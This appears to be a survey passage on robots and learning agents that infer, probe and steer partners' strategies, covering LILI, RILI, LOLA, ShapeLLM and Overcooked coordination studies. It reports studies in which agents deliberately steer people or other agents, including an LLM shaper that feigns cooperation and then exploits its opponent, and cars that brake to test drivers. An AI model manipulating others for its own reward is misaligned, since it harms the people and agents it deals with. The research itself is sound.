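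In hide-and-seek, a seeker robot had to catch a hider who was secretly following one of six to eight routes. A hider who saw the seeker dodged out of sight and then resumed the route. The seeker therefore showed itself to make the hider dodge toward a critical decision point, then slipped out of view to see which way the hider went next. It caught the hider faster than both comparison methods in all four simulated rooms. With real robots, it took 27 time steps on average, compared with 51 for a seeker that chased the hider on sight and 66 for one that explored at random. In the real-robot trials, a researcher again steered the hider, following a route on the seeker's list.

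The method assumes that the robot knows every possible goal and the ways of pursuing it, that the goal never changes, and that people make no mistakes. It also assumes strict turn-taking in which nobody may wait, and the cooking results depend heavily on this rule. The robot can force a choice between sugar and salt only because the cook must act on every turn. In a real kitchen, the cook could pause to see what the robot does next.

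The same group has relaxed some of these assumptions. In *I've Changed My Mind* (2025), the person may switch goals partway through. The robot itself takes many of the actions that would help with a wide range of goals. Since no action can be repeated, the person is left with actions that suit fewer goals and so reveal more about the person's actual goal. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) drops the fixed list of goals. A language model proposes plausible goals from what the person says and does, scores them, and revises the list as the task goes on. It also keeps a one-sentence summary of the interaction, which stops the robot from overreacting to a single ambiguous action.

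### Leading or following

A robot may know both what a person wants and a better way to do the task. Whether it should press for the better way depends on how willing the person is to change. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) have a person and a robot carry a table through a door. The work goes better if the robot faces the door, because its sensor points forward. The person doesn't know this and may prefer to turn the table the other way. If they push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

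In the model, a person's adaptability α is the probability that they switch to the robot's strategy, rather than keep their own, when the two disagree. The person judges the robot's strategy only from its last few actions. The robot doesn't know α, so it keeps a belief over five possible values from 0 to 1 and plans with a POMDP in which α is the only hidden variable.

The robot starts by pushing its own way, which also tests whether the person will adapt. If it starts with equal belief in all five values, it expects the person to switch with probability 0.5. That probability falls to 0.25 after the person has insisted once and to 0.17 after twice. Each further attempt takes time and is less likely to succeed, so the robot soon gives way to a stubborn partner, but it keeps leading one who switches. The POMDP is small enough to solve approximately as a whole, so its solution balances testing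 the person against finishing the job without a hand-tuned λ.

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested this online with 69 people, who clicked buttons to turn the table and watched videos of the result. The researchers kept only people who initially preferred the worse direction. With the adaptive robot, 57 percent ended up using the better direction, compared with 26 percent with a robot trained to learn and follow the person's preference (p = 0.036). A third robot always kept to the better direction, so everyone who worked with it had to switch, and a fifth of them made negative comments about its behavior. People rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than the third robot, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048), and they were no more satisfied with it.

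A robot can misjudge a person's willingness to adapt if it assumes the person's memory is too short. In a pilot with 30 people, the robot assumed that people reacted only to its previous action. In 23 percent of cases, the person and the robot kept swapping strategies, like pedestrians who sidestep the same way in a corridor. When someone gave up on the robot's strategy and went back to their own, the robot had just made the opposite switch, so it mistook their return for willingness to adapt. Assuming a memory of three steps avoided this error.

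### When only the robot can move

Disagreement is inherently penalized when two partners hold the same table, but not when a person steers a robot arm with a joystick, because the arm can ignore the joystick. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, therefore added a penalty for overruling the user. The arm earned 11 points for reaching the better of two bottles and 10 for the other, and lost 0.32 for each step on which it seemed to be heading for a different bottle from the user. Ignoring the discount on later rewards, three steps of disagreement subtract 0.96, almost cancelling the better bottle's 1-point advantage. The robot also had to infer which bottle the user was aiming for, so it kept a joint belief over the goal and α.

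In the experiment, 51 people each chose a bottle, and the researchers designated the other one as "better". Over three trials, 12 of the 16 people with the adaptive arm switched at least once, and 9 used the better bottle in the last trial. Only 2 of the 17 people with an obedient arm, which helped them reach the bottle they wanted, ever switched. Trust was higher in the adaptive arm than in an arm that always went to the better bottle (p = 0.010), and not significantly different from trust in the obedient arm.

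Two details weaken the finding on trust. The researchers warned the users of the adaptive and obedient arms that the robot had "a mind of its own", but they don't report giving that warning to people with the stubborn arm, who may have been more surprised when it ignored them. With 16 or 17 people in a group, the study could also easily have missed a moderate loss of trust compared with the obedient arm. The study shows that people will go along with a persistent robot, but the bottles were interchangeable to the users, so it can't show that they would do so when they cared about the choice, or that they would resist a robot that was wrong.

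Giving way also has a drawback, because people learn to expect it. In a further online study, 58 people carried the table with the robot and then met it in a hallway, where one of them had to step aside. Of those who had insisted on their own way with the table, 79 percent insisted again in the hallway, compared with half of those who had adapted. Some people are probably just more stubborn, but several said they were counting on the robot to give way, with answers such as "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground."

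Among 43 people who repeated the table task, those who had insisted on their own way trusted the robot more after it gave way to them, but only 13 percent of them switched when it tried again. They had also become more confident that their own way worked. The model treats α as fixed during a task, so it leaves out strategies that change between encounters.

### What probing costs

A probe is worth making only if its result could change what the robot does. In the earlier merge game, half the drivers are accommodating and half are pushy. Merging is worth 2.35 in front of an accommodating driver and −4.8 in front of a pushy one, or −1.2 on average, so a car that doesn't know the driver's type waits. If a nudge makes 90 percent of accommodating drivers ease off but only 20 percent of pushy ones, a car that nudges, and merges only if the driver eases off, averages 0.58. The nudge is worth making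 if the delay, annoyance and risk it causes add up to less than 0.58.

If 95 percent of drivers were accommodating, the nudge would not help, because the car should merge even when the driver doesn't ease off. The nudge would still reduce the car's uncertainty, so a planner that rewards information for its own sake could nudge anyway.

A robot can limit the delay by choosing when to test its partner. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that it might disagree with its partner in an open room, where a few lost seconds matter little, to learn how adaptable the partner is before the two reach a narrow corridor. The robot might do this even when the partner is already doing the right thing, and the partner would then be obstructed for no visible reason. Asking a question would sometimes be simpler, although Ghose and colleagues point out that frequent questions are also a burden and that speech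 can interrupt whatever else the person is doing.

Nobody knows how much of this probing people will tolerate on the road. Sadigh and colleagues did not ask their drivers what they thought of being tested, and they warn that a probe may change how a person drives, for example by making a defensive driver aggressive. The car would then be right that the driver is aggressive, but its own probe would have caused the aggression.

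Braking to test whether a driver is paying attention carries the greatest physical risk with distracted drivers, the ones the test is meant to detect. It is safe with attentive drivers. The planner's collision term makes the car brake less for a distracted driver, but that term relies on the car's current belief about the driver, which shifts only after the driver has failed to react. If the driver is equally likely to be attentive or distracted, there is a 50 percent chance that the car first brakes in front of a distracted driver.

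## Learning how another agent's strategy changes, and steering it

An autonomous car and a commuter use the same road every weekday, and the car's job is to slow traffic before a stretch of roadworks. On Monday the car brakes hard in front of the commuter, who slows down too. On Tuesday the commuter recognises the car and overtakes it well before the roadworks. The car's model of the commuter is now out of date, because Monday's braking changed how the commuter responds to the car.

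To predict Tuesday's behaviour from a reward function, the car would need to know what the commuter wants, what the commuter has concluded about the car and how the commuter learns. *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) introduces a simpler method called LILI, for Learning and Influencing Latent Intent. The robot learns a latent strategy, a short list of numbers that summarises how the other agent is currently behaving. Nobody specifies what the numbers mean, and the robot never observes them directly. The robot also learns the latent dynamics, the rule by which the strategy changes after each encounter.

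### How LILI works

LILI assumes that the other agent keeps one strategy throughout an interaction, such as a single commute or a single shot in a game, and may change it before the next. If zⁱ is the strategy in interaction i, the latent dynamics are

zⁱ⁺¹ ~ f( · | zⁱ, τⁱ)

where τⁱ is the robot's record of the interaction. The record contains only the robot's own states, actions and rewards, so the robot doesn't have to see what the other agent did.

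LILI trains three neural networks together. One of them, the encoder, predicts the other agent's next strategy from the record of the last interaction. In principle the prediction should also depend on the previous strategy, but Xie and colleagues leave that strategy out because the record usually reveals it.

Nobody can supply correct values of z to train on, so the decoder provides an indirect check. It receives z along with each state and action in the new interaction, and has to predict the next state and the reward. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to maximise

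Σ_i Σ_t log p(s_{t+1}, r_t | s_t, a_t, zⁱ), where zⁱ = encoder(τⁱ⁻¹)

The sums run over interactions i and the time steps t within each one. Suppose braking gives the car a high reward when the commuter follows it and zero reward when the commuter overtakes. The decoder can't predict the reward for braking unless z distinguishes the two cases, so the encoder has to learn to predict what the commuter will do on Tuesday from Monday's record.

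The third network is the robot's policy, which picks an action given the state and z. Reinforcement learning trains it to maximise

Σ_i γⁱ · E[Σ_t R(s_t, zⁱ)]

This sum covers the current interaction and all future ones, so the robot benefits when its actions lead the other agent to adopt a convenient strategy next time. It can therefore learn to influence the other agent without any extra reward for doing so.

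In the commute, suppose braking hard is worth 3 to the car on a day when the commuter follows it, but makes the commuter avoid the car the next day. The car then earns nothing that day, and because it drives normally, the commuter goes back to following it. Braking gently is worth only 2, but the commuter keeps following. A car that counts only today's reward brakes hard whenever it can and earns 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on. A car that also counts later days does better by braking gently if

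2 / (1 − γ) > 3 / (1 − γ²)

which holds when γ is above 0.5.

Xie and colleagues also built a version of LILI without influence. It predicts the other agent's strategy in the same way, but its policy maximises reward in the current interaction only. Comparing the two versions shows how much of the benefit comes from influence and how much from prediction.

### Trapping a target and drawing a striker's shots

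In a simulated pursuit game, the robot tries to reach a target hidden on a circle. It has to infer the target's location from its reward, which falls with the squared distance between them. After each round, the target moves one step around the circle, in one direction if the robot ended the round inside the circle and in the other if it ended outside. The robot starts each round off-centre, so some hiding places are closer than others.

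The best rival method assumed that the target's moves did not depend on the robot, and it went to the centre of the circle. LILI without influence predicted where the target would be and went straight there. Full LILI stopped short of the target or overshot it to keep the target moving back and forth near the robot's starting point. It earned more reward than the version without influence, and almost as much as a robot that was given the target's location.

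Influence made no difference in simulated driving, where the robot had to overtake a driver who would merge into whichever lane the robot had last used. All of the driver's strategies were equally good for the robot, so it had nothing to gain by steering the driver towards one of them.

The main physical test was air hockey between two robot arms. The striker aimed left, middle or right, always away from where the learning robot had last blocked. The learning robot could see how far up the table the puck was, but not where the striker was aiming. When it moved at random, it blocked 18 percent of shots. With ordinary reinforcement learning and no model of the striker's strategy, it learned to cover one half of the table and blocked 44 percent of the last 100 shots. With LILI, it blocked 91 percent.

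The robot also earned a bonus for blocking on the left. When the robot didn't try to influence the striker, the striker aimed at the three places equally often. Full LILI led the striker to aim left 41 percent of the time and raised the robot's average reward per shot from 1.0 to 1.15. The striker could aim left at most 50 percent of the time, because it never aimed at the same place twice in a row. It followed the same rule throughout, which the robot exploited by choosing where to block.

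A human expert then took over as striker and also aimed away from the last block. After ten minutes of practice, the expert played 40 recorded shots. The robot blocked 18 with no strategy model and 29 with a version of LILI that did not try to influence the striker. Xie and colleagues had found the influencing policy too brittle to use with people because it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which worked against another robot but failed more often when a person's shot was imperfect. Pandemic restrictions on the laboratory also ruled out a planned study with ten or more players. The experiment therefore showed that LILI could influence a robot and could better predict one person who was following a known rule.

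### Making a partner easier to predict

Learning a partner's latent dynamics takes a lot of experience, and the robot also has to learn a good response to every strategy the partner might adopt. In *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions*, Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021) suggest that the robot should instead get its partner to settle on one strategy. In their beach volleyball example, when the ball falls between two teammates, one can step back so that the other knows to go for it. If the same player steps back every time, neither has to guess who will take the ball.

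Their method, SILI (Stable Influencing of Latent Intent), keeps LILI's encoder and decoder but changes the reward:

total reward = (1 − λ) · task reward + λ · stability reward

The stability reward is the negative of the distance between the partner's last two predicted strategies, each represented as a list of numbers. Small differences between these lists were a noisy signal, so in most tests Wang and colleagues sorted the strategies into a few categories. The reward was then 0 if the category stayed the same and −1 if it changed.

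This can make the robot accept less task reward than it could get. Suppose the task reward averages 0.6 per step with a stable partner and, once the robot has learned to keep up, 0.8 with a partner who keeps switching strategies. When λ is above 1/6, the robot still prefers the stable partner. Wang and colleagues point out that stabilising should not reduce the robot's reward in the long run if one of the strategies the partner can settle on is at least as good for the robot as any other. The robot also has to be able to stabilise its partner, which it could not do with the air hockey striker, who changes aim after every shot.

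SILI did well in simulations where the partner could settle into a stable strategy. In a driving task with a hazard in the middle lane, the other driver consistently merged right if the robot car merged left early enough, and otherwise tried to cut the robot off. SILI was the only method that learned to avoid every collision.

In another task, a robot had to reach a goal that only its partner knew. The partner communicated the goal in a code that changed at random unless the robot passed close by. SILI learned to take this detour and earned more reward than a robot that knew the current code but had to keep relearning how to use it. LILI also found the detour after about 1,250 interactions, but abandoned it because it reduced its immediate reward. It helped SILI that the robot could observe whether the code had changed. Wang and colleagues did not test SILI with people.

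### Partners who adapt in different ways

LILI and SILI assume that every partner adapts by the same rule. Suppose half of all commuters avoid a car after it brakes hard, and the other half follow it more closely afterward. The record of the day it braked looks the same for both groups, so a robot that relies on only the last interaction can at best predict the average. It can tell the groups apart only by looking back over several days.

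Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022), in *RILI*, therefore gave the encoder the last four interactions instead of one. The name stands for Robustly Influencing Latent Intent. In an extended version, Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, split the encoder's job into three steps. One network summarises each interaction as a strategy z. Another reads the last four strategies and outputs a second list of numbers, d, which describes how this partner adapts. A third combines them:

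zⁱ⁺¹ = predictor(d, zⁱ, τⁱ)

The policy receives z and d, along with a measure of how uncertain they are, so it can act cautiously when the robot doesn't yet have a good model of its partner.

In simulations, the partner had a 1 percent chance of changing its rule after each interaction. One version of the circle game drew the rules from a continuous range, so the robot met about 300 different rules in 30,000 interactions. RILI came to perform about as well as a robot that knew where the target was. LILI and SILI did no better than a robot with no strategy model, which just went to the centre. When Parekh and Losey switched off learning and brought back the first five partners, RILI could still coordinate with them.

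They also asked people online how they would evade the robot, and turned the answers into four new simulated partners. Every method did worse at first. RILI recovered over the next 1,000 interactions, far more than most people would put up with.

Parekh and colleagues had already addressed this delay with a variant called RILI-Transfer. When the robot meets a new partner, it stops updating its policy and retrains only the networks that predict the partner's strategy and the resulting reward. It then takes 10 to 80 movement sequences that it used with earlier partners and chooses the one with the highest predicted reward. This works only if one of those sequences suits the new partner.

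### RILI with people

RILI's developers compared it with the earlier methods in three user studies:

| Task | People | Rounds | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing blocks for a tower | 18 | 35 per person | SILI | Higher reward in the last five rounds (p < .001) |
| Tag on a computer screen | 22 | 15,000 per method in total | LILI | Caught people 37 percent more often (p < .001) |
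| Choosing the same block as a person | 11 | 30 per person and method | LILI | More matching blocks with 10 of 11 people (p < .001) |

In the passing task, a robot arm pushed four coloured blocks across a table, and a person stacked them. The robot was trying to get the person to build a particular tower, but only the robot knew which one. RILI-Transfer learned to push the blocks different distances so that people picked them up in a useful order. SILI often pushed them all a similar distance, and people then stacked them more or less at random.

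The robot did influence people, but Parekh and colleagues had told the participants how to respond. They worried that everyone would put the nearest block at the bottom, so they instructed one group to build from the top down, another from the middle out and a third from the ends in. The robot had trained with simulated versions of two of those rules. Its success shows that it can work out which rule a person is using, but people without instructions might not follow any rule so consistently. The statistical test also appears to treat 90 rounds from 18 people as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

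Players in the tag study chose their own tactics but could move at most a quarter of the way around the circle each time. The robot began with no experience of the game and kept learning as one player replaced another. It caught a player if it ended within half the circle's radius of them.

The robot started each round in the upper half of the circle, so it earned more when people hid there. Over the last 1,000 rounds, people hid in the upper half significantly more often with RILI than with LILI, even though they were trying to get away and had no reason to help the robot. But each person played about 680 rounds per method on average, so the last 1,000 probably came from only about two people, whose habits may have differed by chance.

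The matching study mainly tested prediction. The robot had practised for 10,000 rounds with simulated people who copied it, avoided its last choice or ignored it. Then it had 30 rounds to adapt to a real person, whose choices it could infer only from its own reward. LILI chose the middle of five blocks in 87 percent of rounds, although people chose it in only 34 percent. The middle block was a safe guess, because the robot's reward depended on how close it came to the person's block. RILI chose the middle block in 24 percent of rounds, and the people working with it chose it in 22 percent. Parekh and Losey had asked the participants to pick a pattern and stick to it, which may have made them easier to predict.

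Parekh and Losey also derived a guarantee about people the robot hasn't met. If costs range from 0 to 1 and the robot has stopped learning, then with probability at least 1 − δ

average cost with new people ≤ average cost with the N people met + √[(KL + log(2√N / δ)) / 2N]

KL measures how far training has moved the robot's estimates of z and d from their starting distribution. Even if KL were zero, the margin after meeting 22 people would be 0.34 at 95 percent confidence. Reducing it to 0.06 would take about 1,000 people. The guarantee also holds only if the new people come from the same population as the old ones, so it would not cover a robot trained with students and then used in a factory.

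Having the robot practise with simulated partners saves human time, but it may adapt slowly to people who behave unlike any of those partners. Other researchers instead learn latent strategies from recorded human play. Sagheb and colleagues treat LILI, SILI and RILI as special cases of a wider framework.

### Shaping how another machine learns

Xie and colleagues acknowledge that another agent's strategy may not be predictable in the way LILI requires if that agent also uses reinforcement learning. Research on opponent shaping starts from this case and looks for ways to affect what the other agent learns. "Opponent" here means any other agent, including a partner.

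Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first such method, known as LOLA. Let w₁ and w₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected total rewards. An ordinary or "naive" learner adjusts w₁ to increase V₁(w₁, w₂), as if the other agent would stay as it is. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

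V₁(w₁, w₂ + Δw₂), where Δw₂ = η · ∇₂V₂(w₁, w₂)

Δw₂ is the step that a naive opponent is about to take, and η is its learning rate. ∇₁ and ∇₂ are slopes with respect to w₁ and w₂. Because the opponent's step depends on w₁, the LOLA agent can differentiate through it, which gives the update

w₁ ← w₁ + δ · ∇₁V₁ + δη · (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

δ is the LOLA agent's own learning rate. The δ · ∇₁V₁ term is ordinary learning. In the last term, ∇₁∇₂V₂ gives the effect of a small change in w₁ on what the opponent learns, and ∇₂V₁ gives the effect of that on the LOLA agent's reward. The 2016 driving planner by Sadigh and colleagues has a similar term for the effect of a car's plan on a driver's best response. LOLA applies the idea to a step of learning instead of a single reaction.

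Take two cars that learn from experience. Car 1 chooses a level of courtesy x, and car 2 chooses how readily to yield, y. Courtesy costs car 1 something, and yielding pays off for car 2 only if car 1 is courteous:

V₁ = y − x²/2

V₂ = xy − y²/2

If both cars are naive learners, car 1 learns that courtesy only lowers its reward, so x falls to 0. Car 2 then learns to stop yielding, and both earn 0. LOLA's extra term adds η to the slope that car 1 follows, so x settles at η. If η = 1, car 2 learns to yield by 1 as well, and each car earns 0.5.

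LOLA looks only one learning step ahead, which is a weakness when the other agent learns slowly. In the example, if car 2 learns with η = 0.1, car 1 settles on a courtesy of 0.1 and earns only 0.095, even though a courtesy of 1 would eventually have earned it 0.5.

### Tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Foerster and colleagues' main test was the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. In a single round, defecting is better whatever the other player does. When the game repeats, players can respond to what happened before. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

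Pairs of naive learners ended up defecting, with an average reward of −1.98 per round. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, close to full cooperation. Over 50 training runs, their policies matched tit-for-tat 81 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for naive learners. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. An opponent that learns from experience then learns to cooperate, because defecting earns it less reward.

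A LOLA agent also beat a naive learner, scoring −1.28 to the learner's −1.54, but both did better than two naive learners playing each other. Foerster and colleagues then tried an agent that assumed its opponent was using LOLA. It gained nothing from this assumption, and both players did slightly worse than two ordinary LOLA agents. Shaping also helped in matching pennies, a simplified version of rock-paper-scissors. Naive learners kept changing their strategies in response to each other, while LOLA agents settled on the equilibrium of choosing at random.

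These results came from agents that could read each other's policy parameters and calculate the slopes exactly. When LOLA agents estimated the slopes from sampled games, their average reward fell to −1.17. Foerster and colleagues also tested a game in which two agents collect coloured coins, and an agent loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80 percent of the time when they could read each other's parameters, and about 60 percent when they had to estimate each other's policies from behaviour. Naive learners took coins of either colour.

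In these experiments with sampled games, the agents' policies stayed fixed during each batch of games and changed only afterwards. Foerster and colleagues note that autonomous cars could learn this way if a company collected data from its whole fleet and periodically sent out a new policy. People are a harder case because they don't expose their parameters, and these experiments don't show that people learn through small gradient steps.

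### Dropping LOLA's assumptions

LOLA assumes that its opponent is a naive learner with a known learning rule. *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is inconsistent when two LOLA agents meet, because each wrongly treats the other as naive. The paper calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. LOLA can also push agents away from a stable solution they have already reached.

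Model-Free Opponent Shaping, or M-FOS (2022), does not need what *AI Finds A Way* (2026) calls an explicit model of the opponent. It treats the opponent's whole learning process as one long game. An inner agent plays ordinary episodes, the opponent updates its policy after each one, and an outer agent adjusts the inner agent to maximise reward over the whole series. The outer agent learns by trial and error how its choices affect what the opponent learns, so it needs neither the opponent's learning rule nor derivatives of it. It can also plan many learning steps ahead. M-FOS resembles LILI, which also learns from a series of interactions and maximises reward across all of them.

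M-FOS is hard to scale because it needs two agents. A later method, SHAPER (2024), merges them into one recurrent neural network that keeps its memory between episodes.

Advantage Alignment (2025) makes shaping cheaper in a different way. An action's advantage is how much better it is for an agent than that agent's average in the same situation. With two agents, the formula in *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) amounts to

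adjusted advantage = A₁ + c · (discounted sum of past A₁) · A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the action's advantages for the agent itself and for the other agent, and c is a positive constant. If past rounds have gone well for the agent, the formula favours actions that also help the other agent. If they have gone badly, it favours actions that hurt the other agent. Suppose c = 0.5 and an action has A₁ = 0.4 and A₂ = 1. A past sum of 2 raises the action's score to 1.4, and a past sum of −2 lowers it to −0.6. The result resembles tit-for-tat, although nobody programs it in. The method works with more than two agents, continuous actions and incomplete information, and the 2026 paper applies it to a simulation of investment decisions.

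By late 2026, researchers were also trying to find shaping rules automatically instead of deriving them by hand, as in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026).

### Language models as shapers and learners

Large language models increasingly deal with one another as agents, and ordinary training can make them poor partners. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when several open-source models learned by playing against each other, they consistently became greedy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and two games about dividing things up. The researchers used Advantage Alignment to train models to cooperate while being hard to exploit.

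In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) asked whether one language model can shape another through play alone. In their method, ShapeLLM, the shaper's prompt includes a running count of each outcome. The opponent updates its policy after every episode of 20 rounds, while the shaper updates only after five episodes. The shaper therefore acts like a Stackelberg leader, keeping its policy fixed while the opponent adjusts to it.

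The payoffs here were positive, with 1 each for mutual defection:

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

Chicken has the same structure as the merge. Each player can swerve or go straight, and they crash if neither swerves. When two ordinary learners played, one ended up going straight and the other swerving, but which one went straight varied between runs. The shaper stopped swerving early in training, and its opponent learned to swerve. In stag hunt, both players do best if they cooperate, but each has a safer option with a lower reward. Ordinary learners took the safer option in 90 percent of runs, while the shaper led its opponent to cooperate in every run.

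In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper learned to exploit its opponent instead of playing tit-for-tat. It cooperated enough at first to keep its opponent cooperating, then defected more and more. The opponent ended up with 0.10 per round, although it could have guaranteed itself at least 1 by always defecting. A more capable learner might have noticed that it was being exploited. Garcia Segura and colleagues used a single small model with two billion parameters, and each player could choose only between two one-word moves, with no chance to negotiate. Giving a player the summary of past play without training it as a shaper did not produce the same advantage, so the summary alone does not explain the result.

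The same method also led to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when Garcia Segura and colleagues changed the shaper's reward to be highest for mutual cooperation. The opponent then averaged 2.86 per round, although its own payoffs were unchanged. Whether shaping helped or hurt the opponent therefore depended on the shaper's reward.

In other work, an agent shapes its opponent's beliefs rather than the parameters of the opponent's policy. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) reports that this can improve behaviour in simple games where the players' interests partly conflict. In games with hidden roles, the results depended heavily on how accurately the agent estimated future reward and how much weight its updates gave the shaping term.

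## Learning human models from data and testing them with people

The robot that learned to play tag with people needed 15,000 rounds of practice. Few robots can practice that much with people, and a car can't safely learn by cutting drivers off thousands of times, so robots often train against a model of a person. Researchers have to build that model, then test whether a robot that does well with it also does well with people.

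### Agents that train with copies of themselves

Much of the evidence comes from a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues introduced in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup on a plate and serve it. The team earns 20 points for each soup served.

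The standard way to train a game-playing agent is self-play, in which it practises with copies of itself. Self-play has produced agents that beat experts at Go, but Carroll and colleagues argue that it suits competition better than cooperation. In competition, an agent trained to face a perfect opponent does at least as well against one that makes mistakes. In one of their cooperative examples, an agent heads for a reward of 8 because it expects its partner to choose well, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst outcome in the game.

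To build a human model, the researchers recorded pairs of people playing in five kitchens, with about 16 recordings per kitchen. They used behaviour cloning, which trains a neural network to predict a person's next action from the current situation. They trained the model on half of the recordings and used the other half to train a second model, which stood in for people in simulated tests. They then used reinforcement learning to train an agent with the first model as its partner. In simulation, self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and far worse with the stand-in. The agent trained with the human model did much better with the stand-in than the self-play agents did.

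Sixty people recruited online then played in all five kitchens, each person with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = .01) and than agents from a small population that had trained together (p < .01). It scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the other two kinds of agent in the remaining two. These results exclude games in which people mostly blocked the agent to see how it would react. With those games included, the advantage over self-play was not quite significant (p = .06).

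The self-play agents had rigid habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they acted as if everyone would move in one direction at each stage of the task, and they kept bumping into people coming the other way until the person gave up. The agent trained with the human model kept to the shorter route when fetching a finished soup, but adapted to the person's route when carrying onions. People partly made up for the self-play agents' habits by learning to work around them, which probably explains why the gap between the two kinds of agent was smaller than in simulation.

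The human model was crude. It sometimes got stuck, so the researchers made it move at random after three steps in one place. In two kitchens it imitated people very poorly, and the agent trained with it did worse there. The model also never adapted to its partner, so the agent could not learn from it that people adapt.

### Training with a varied population

The human model may have helped only because its erratic play exposed the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but conceded that enough variety might close most of the gap without any human data.

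*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) tested a method called Fictitious Co-Play. The method trains several self-play agents separately and saves copies of each at different stages of training. Agents trained separately tend to develop different habits, and the early copies play like beginners. A new agent then learns to play well with all the saved copies, which stay fixed. When paired with people, this agent scored significantly higher than self-play agents and agents trained with a behaviour-cloning model, and people strongly preferred it.

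An agent trained only with partners that all maximise the same score may not adapt to people who want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and fetches only tomatoes. The Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions anyway, which made the soup worthless. The paper proposes also training with partners that have biased preferences.

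Another approach is to train an agent with partners that follow deliberately different conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested one such agent and three others with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. Only the agent trained this way scored higher than the 3.25 that people averaged with an expert human (p = 0.045).

More recent methods also address how the agent uses what it has learned. The agent in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) infers its partner's strategy during the game. When the researchers stopped it from revising its estimate and switched its partner halfway through, its reward dropped. *PopGen* (2026) checked whether agents take on the work their partner leaves undone. With a simulated partner that only fetched plates and served, a self-play agent put no onions in the pot, while the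 paper's own agent put in about five per game. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trained its agent with a range of deliberately suboptimal partners, which reduced collisions in games with 40 people. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) argues that agents should learn to steer their team as well as train with varied partners.

Nearly all this research trains and tests agents in the same kitchens, but a household robot would meet new people in new kitchens. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts over 700 papers on coordinating with new partners in *Overcooked*, only a handful of which vary the kitchen during training. One of those, from 2025, found that agents trained by self-play alone worked well with people if their training covered many randomly generated kitchens. Carroll and colleagues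 had suggested this possibility in 2019.

Zhang and colleagues vary both by training six partners across generated kitchens, keeping copies of each from early, middle and late in training, and training a new agent with them. The new agent also has to predict the next state of the game, which it can do well only by anticipating its partner. Seventy-three people played 200-step games with each of six agents. The new agent scored significantly higher than the other five, although it had never trained in the two test kitchens and four of the others had. People also found it more adaptable and less frustrating.

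More variety among partners does not explain this result. Zhang and colleagues' partners scored 0.30 on a scale of how differently the partners in a population behave in the same situation, while those built for diverse conventions scored 0.43.

In this game, agents trained without human data have therefore outperformed those trained with a simple imitation of people. However, artificial partners that try to score well already have roughly the right objective because the two cooks share a reward, which we can't assume of drivers.

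### Influence that no recording contains

Artificial partners are less useful when a robot has to correct mistakes that only people make. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) trained agents to steer people towards better choices. They used offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from a fixed set of data. The agents learned only from recordings of human pairs, with no simulator and no practice with people.

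People in such recordings rarely try to influence each other, but the recordings may still contain the pieces of a strategy for doing so. In one game, a player picks up a plate, changes their mind and leaves it on the counter. In another, a player who was doing something else notices a plate within reach, picks it up and serves the soup. Putting a plate next to a partner should therefore get the partner to serve, even if no pair ever did this. Researchers call joining fragments this way "stitching".

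It works because the agent learns the value of each action from the value of the situation that follows:

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ · Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and a′ is what the agent would do there. Suppose a soup is worth 40 if the partner serves it, γ is 0.99, and the partner in the second recording serves ten steps after noticing the plate. A plate beside the partner is then worth 40 × 0.99¹⁰ = 36.2. The player in the first recording gained nothing from putting a plate there, but the action is still worth 0.99 × 36.2 = 35.8 because it leads to that situation. An agent trained by imitation would put plates down only as often as people did.

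The same equation can mislead the agent about actions that nobody in the recordings took. The network still assigns them values, some of those values will be too high by chance, and the agent will pick exactly those actions. With no new trials, nothing corrects the error. Hong and colleagues therefore use conservative Q-learning, which adds a penalty during training:

penalty = α · (average of log Σ_a exp Q(s, a) − average of Q for the recorded actions)

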